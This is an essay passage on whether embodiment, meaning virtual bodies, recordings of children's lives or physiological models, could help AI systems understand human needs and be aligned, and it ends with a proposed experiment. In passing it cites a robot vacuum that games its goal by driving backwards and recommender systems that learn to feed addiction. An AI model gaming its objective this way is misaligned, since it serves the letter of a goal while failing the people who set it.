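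The tests of the agent had little to do with human needs. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it walked to the red one, so it could work out what an indirect instruction referred to. It could complete another task, "Go to sleep in the shelter", without being tired. People, software checks or another Gemini model decided whether it had succeeded. The agent's body wasn't always human either, since one of its training games was Goat Simulator 3.

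Designers could make a virtual body much more informative. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest agents that must find a resource to keep their sight sharp, or that can lose limbs. A virtual humanoid with Ines's weak grip could practise in thousands of kitchens and find out which taps and lids she can't open, including some that nobody has written about.

### Embodied AI as a route to alignment

Some researchers think that training with a body would also make AI systems easier to align. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, argue roughly as follows:

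1. Language models learn from fixed collections of data, which are expensive to prepare and can contain hidden biases.
2. An embodied agent gathers its own data by acting and seeing what happens.
3. Its developers can therefore spend less effort on editing data and more on building simulators and setting goals that reflect human values.
4. Setting goals is easier than editing data, and people already have instincts for it from raising children and training pets.

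They accept that such agents would still need oversight. Even so, the fourth step is doubtful, because the programmer whose robot vacuum learned to drive backwards also thought he had set a sensible goal. Parents can be vague about goals because a child already shares most of their needs.

Paolo and colleagues consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models because these systems learn from how users react, and they see more natural opportunities to align them. But they acknowledge that the same systems can feed addictive behaviour, so the example also counts against their argument. A system may learn from billions of clicks what holds people's attention without learning what they would want on reflection.

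A further problem with training in a simulator is that the simulated world contains only the human needs that somebody put into it. Cruz argues that embodied systems will share our moral foundations, and for this argument he counts a virtual body as equivalent to a real one. Designers could build a virtual care home with limited supplies, in which residents have levels of thirst, pain and tiredness. But if they don't think of the patient who is too embarrassed to ask for water, no simulated resident will behave like her. After ten million simulated days, an agent might be very confident that anyone who doesn't ask for water isn't thirsty.

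A language model could play the residents, and they might then be embarrassed, because the model has read about embarrassment. Information theory still sets a limit. Let H be the facts about human needs, D everything that the designers and their data contain about those needs, and S what happens in the simulation. If S depends on H only through D, then

I(H; S) ≤ I(H; D)

where I is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the simulation can't contain more information about human needs than went into it.

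But a simulation can make information easier to use. Its designers may know the laws of mechanics and the strength of an arthritic hand without having worked out which supermarket jars that hand can open. The objection is therefore serious for needs that nobody has noticed, but weaker for unnoticed consequences of known needs.

### Growing up among people

Real people have needs that no designer listed. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* raises the possibility that agents which learn by continuously interacting with people would form representations closer to human values. Developers might start with a weak system, correct it as parents correct a child, and give it more freedom as its judgement improved.

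No result comes close to this yet, but researchers have trained models on recordings of childhood. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This is about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The model learned to match each video frame with what someone was saying at the time.

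Vong and colleagues then gave the model a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time for 22 things from the child's life, and 34.7% of the time for 64 kinds of object in unfamiliar pictures. Guessing would give 25%. One mistake was connecting the word "hand" with sand, because people talked about hands mainly when the child was playing in sand.

A much larger study, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Its model scored 81.6% on 60 common objects when its vision system had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images, but did far worse when that system learned from the children's videos alone. About a tenth of the frames came with speech about something visible, and using only those frames raised the best score to 88.8%.

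Both studies tested the names of objects, and Vong and colleagues say that beliefs and intentions were beyond the scope of their work. A model that can pick out a cup may not know whether a child holding one out wants more juice or wants her father to have a sip.

The models also couldn't control what they saw, while the child with the camera could at least choose where to look. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which two kittens shared a carousel. One kitten controlled the movement and the other was carried along. Both saw the same things, but only the first developed normal vision. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real childhood by having a model learn from the recordings once, in the order in which they happened, though the model still couldn't reach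 for anything.

A real upbringing would take a lot of people's time. Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, so five years would require 20,000 hours in human company. Running a simulated world faster than real time wouldn't reduce those hours, because the adults would still have to interact at normal speed. But developers could copy the finished system. The Technium, a technology blog, mentions an argument that an AI would need a body only once, and could then pass on what it had learned to minds without one. Copying would let many systems benefit from one upbringing, but they would also inherit the mistakes and peculiarities of the people who provided it.

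### Having a body and modelling one

If an AI system learned a body model by having a body, a copy without a body would still have that model, much as a dancer who can no longer walk still knows what a leap takes. A system could also get a body model from measurements, even if no system had ever had a body.

Fatigue from hard effort is a good example. Exercise scientists often describe it with two numbers, the power a person can keep up for a long time and a limited reserve that drains when they work harder than that. If P is the power they are producing, C the power they can sustain and R the reserve, they will be exhausted after

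t = R ÷ (P − C)

Suppose George can sustain 60 watts and has a reserve of 3,000 joules for effort above that, and that climbing two flights of stairs takes him 4,800 joules. At 160 watts, the climb lasts 30 seconds, and his reserve runs out just as he reaches the top. At 100 watts, it lasts 48 seconds and uses 1,920 joules of his reserve, leaving over a third. A robot with no muscles could use this calculation to suggest a slower pace, while a carer who relied on how her own legs felt might go too fast.

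The model won't cover every kind of tiredness. George may be worn out from a bad night or from grief, and his reserve may be smaller when he is ill. The model also doesn't include how he weighs rest against other things he wants. If his daughter is waiting upstairs, he may prefer to get there early, even if he arrives out of breath.

Pain is harder to predict because it doesn't closely follow injury. Someone who has lost a hand may feel pain where it used to be, while a footballer may not notice a torn ligament until the match is over. A model of only muscles and skin would get both cases wrong, so a pain model would also have to include nerves and the brain. Researchers would have to check it against what people report, since no instrument measures pain directly. The model would therefore use many people's reports to estimate a new patient's pain, and wouldn't replace asking. It would be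 most useful for patients who can't speak, but its predictions would also be hardest to check in those patients.

A body model could also cover needs that nobody feels. *EA's brain over body bias and the embodied value problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI systems should be aligned with "body values", which are implicit in the human body's adaptations. Dobson discusses the worry that understanding these values well enough could take longer than building very capable AI. One reply is that the body has value only because it affects a person's experience. On that view, a system wouldn't have to protect George's liver for its own sake, but it would still need to know what the liver does, because George will feel the effects if it fails.

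### Simulating a whole person

Researchers could in principle extend a physiological model until it included every nerve cell in one person's brain. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and nobody knows how much detail about each one the model would need. If the model worked, developers could ask the simulated person what the real person wants.

Running a simulation of George's brain might create a person. If a mind depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, not on what they are made of, then an accurate enough simulation would think and feel. It would have George's memories, and it might be terrified to find itself in a computer.

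Searle replied to this kind of argument that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason to doubt such arguments, as it holds that feelings require a physical body maintained by a living process. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether a mind is more like a calculation or a rainstorm.

This uncertainty creates a dilemma. Finding out whether George would mind an open bathroom door would require opening the door on the simulated George, and testing a thousand variations might mean humiliating someone a thousand times. A more faithful simulation gives more useful answers, but there is also a stronger reason not to run it. A model of only George's muscles and joints doesn't raise this concern.

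A machine that consulted a simulated George might not understand him either, because it would be like a carer who knew nothing about George but could always phone his twin.

### An experiment to isolate the effect of a body

None of the studies above shows whether bodily training improves a system's understanding of people. The SIMA Team's comparison of one model before and after training suggests how to find out. Researchers could make five copies of a language model and give each different extra training:

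| Copy | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Active | Controls a virtual humanoid that does household tasks |
| Passenger | Receives recordings of everything the active copy saw, did and caused |
| Reader | Reads detailed descriptions of the same events |
| Desk worker | Practises computer tasks that involve no body |
| Control | Continues with ordinary text |

All five would use the same amount of computing and keep training on the same sample of ordinary text. The SIMA Team found that mixing in such data was crucial for preserving a model's original abilities.

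The test would need human needs that the models couldn't have read about. Researchers could recruit the first users of a new kind of artificial hand, or volunteers who spend a week with one elbow in a stiff brace, and keep their accounts offline until the test was over. It could run as follows:

1. Each volunteer makes a series of choices, such as whether to accept help with buttons in front of colleagues.
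2. Each copy of the model reads a short description of the volunteer and may ask three questions.
3. The copy predicts what the volunteer would choose, including after one fact changes. For example, the colleagues might leave the room.
4. It also plans the volunteer's morning, and the researchers count how many of the volunteer's needs it considers without prompting.

The researchers would score questions about movement, inner feelings and social life separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct, they would need about 1,250 independent predictions from each copy. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two copies can differ by chance.

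If the reader did as well as the active copy, written descriptions would have been enough. If only the passenger did as well, the recordings would have supplied something the descriptions lacked, but choosing the actions would have added nothing. If the active copy did better only on questions about movement, that would suggest that a body helps a system judge grips and reaches but not embarrassment.

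If all five copies did equally well, bodies might still be useful, since a virtual humanoid that never tires could hardly teach a model about tiredness. The researchers could add a sixth copy whose virtual body gets tired, and reward it for keeping its fatigue within limits. If that copy was better than the others at predicting when an exhausted volunteer would give up on cooking dinner, that would be direct evidence that a machine can learn something about human tiredness from having a simple form of tiredness itself.
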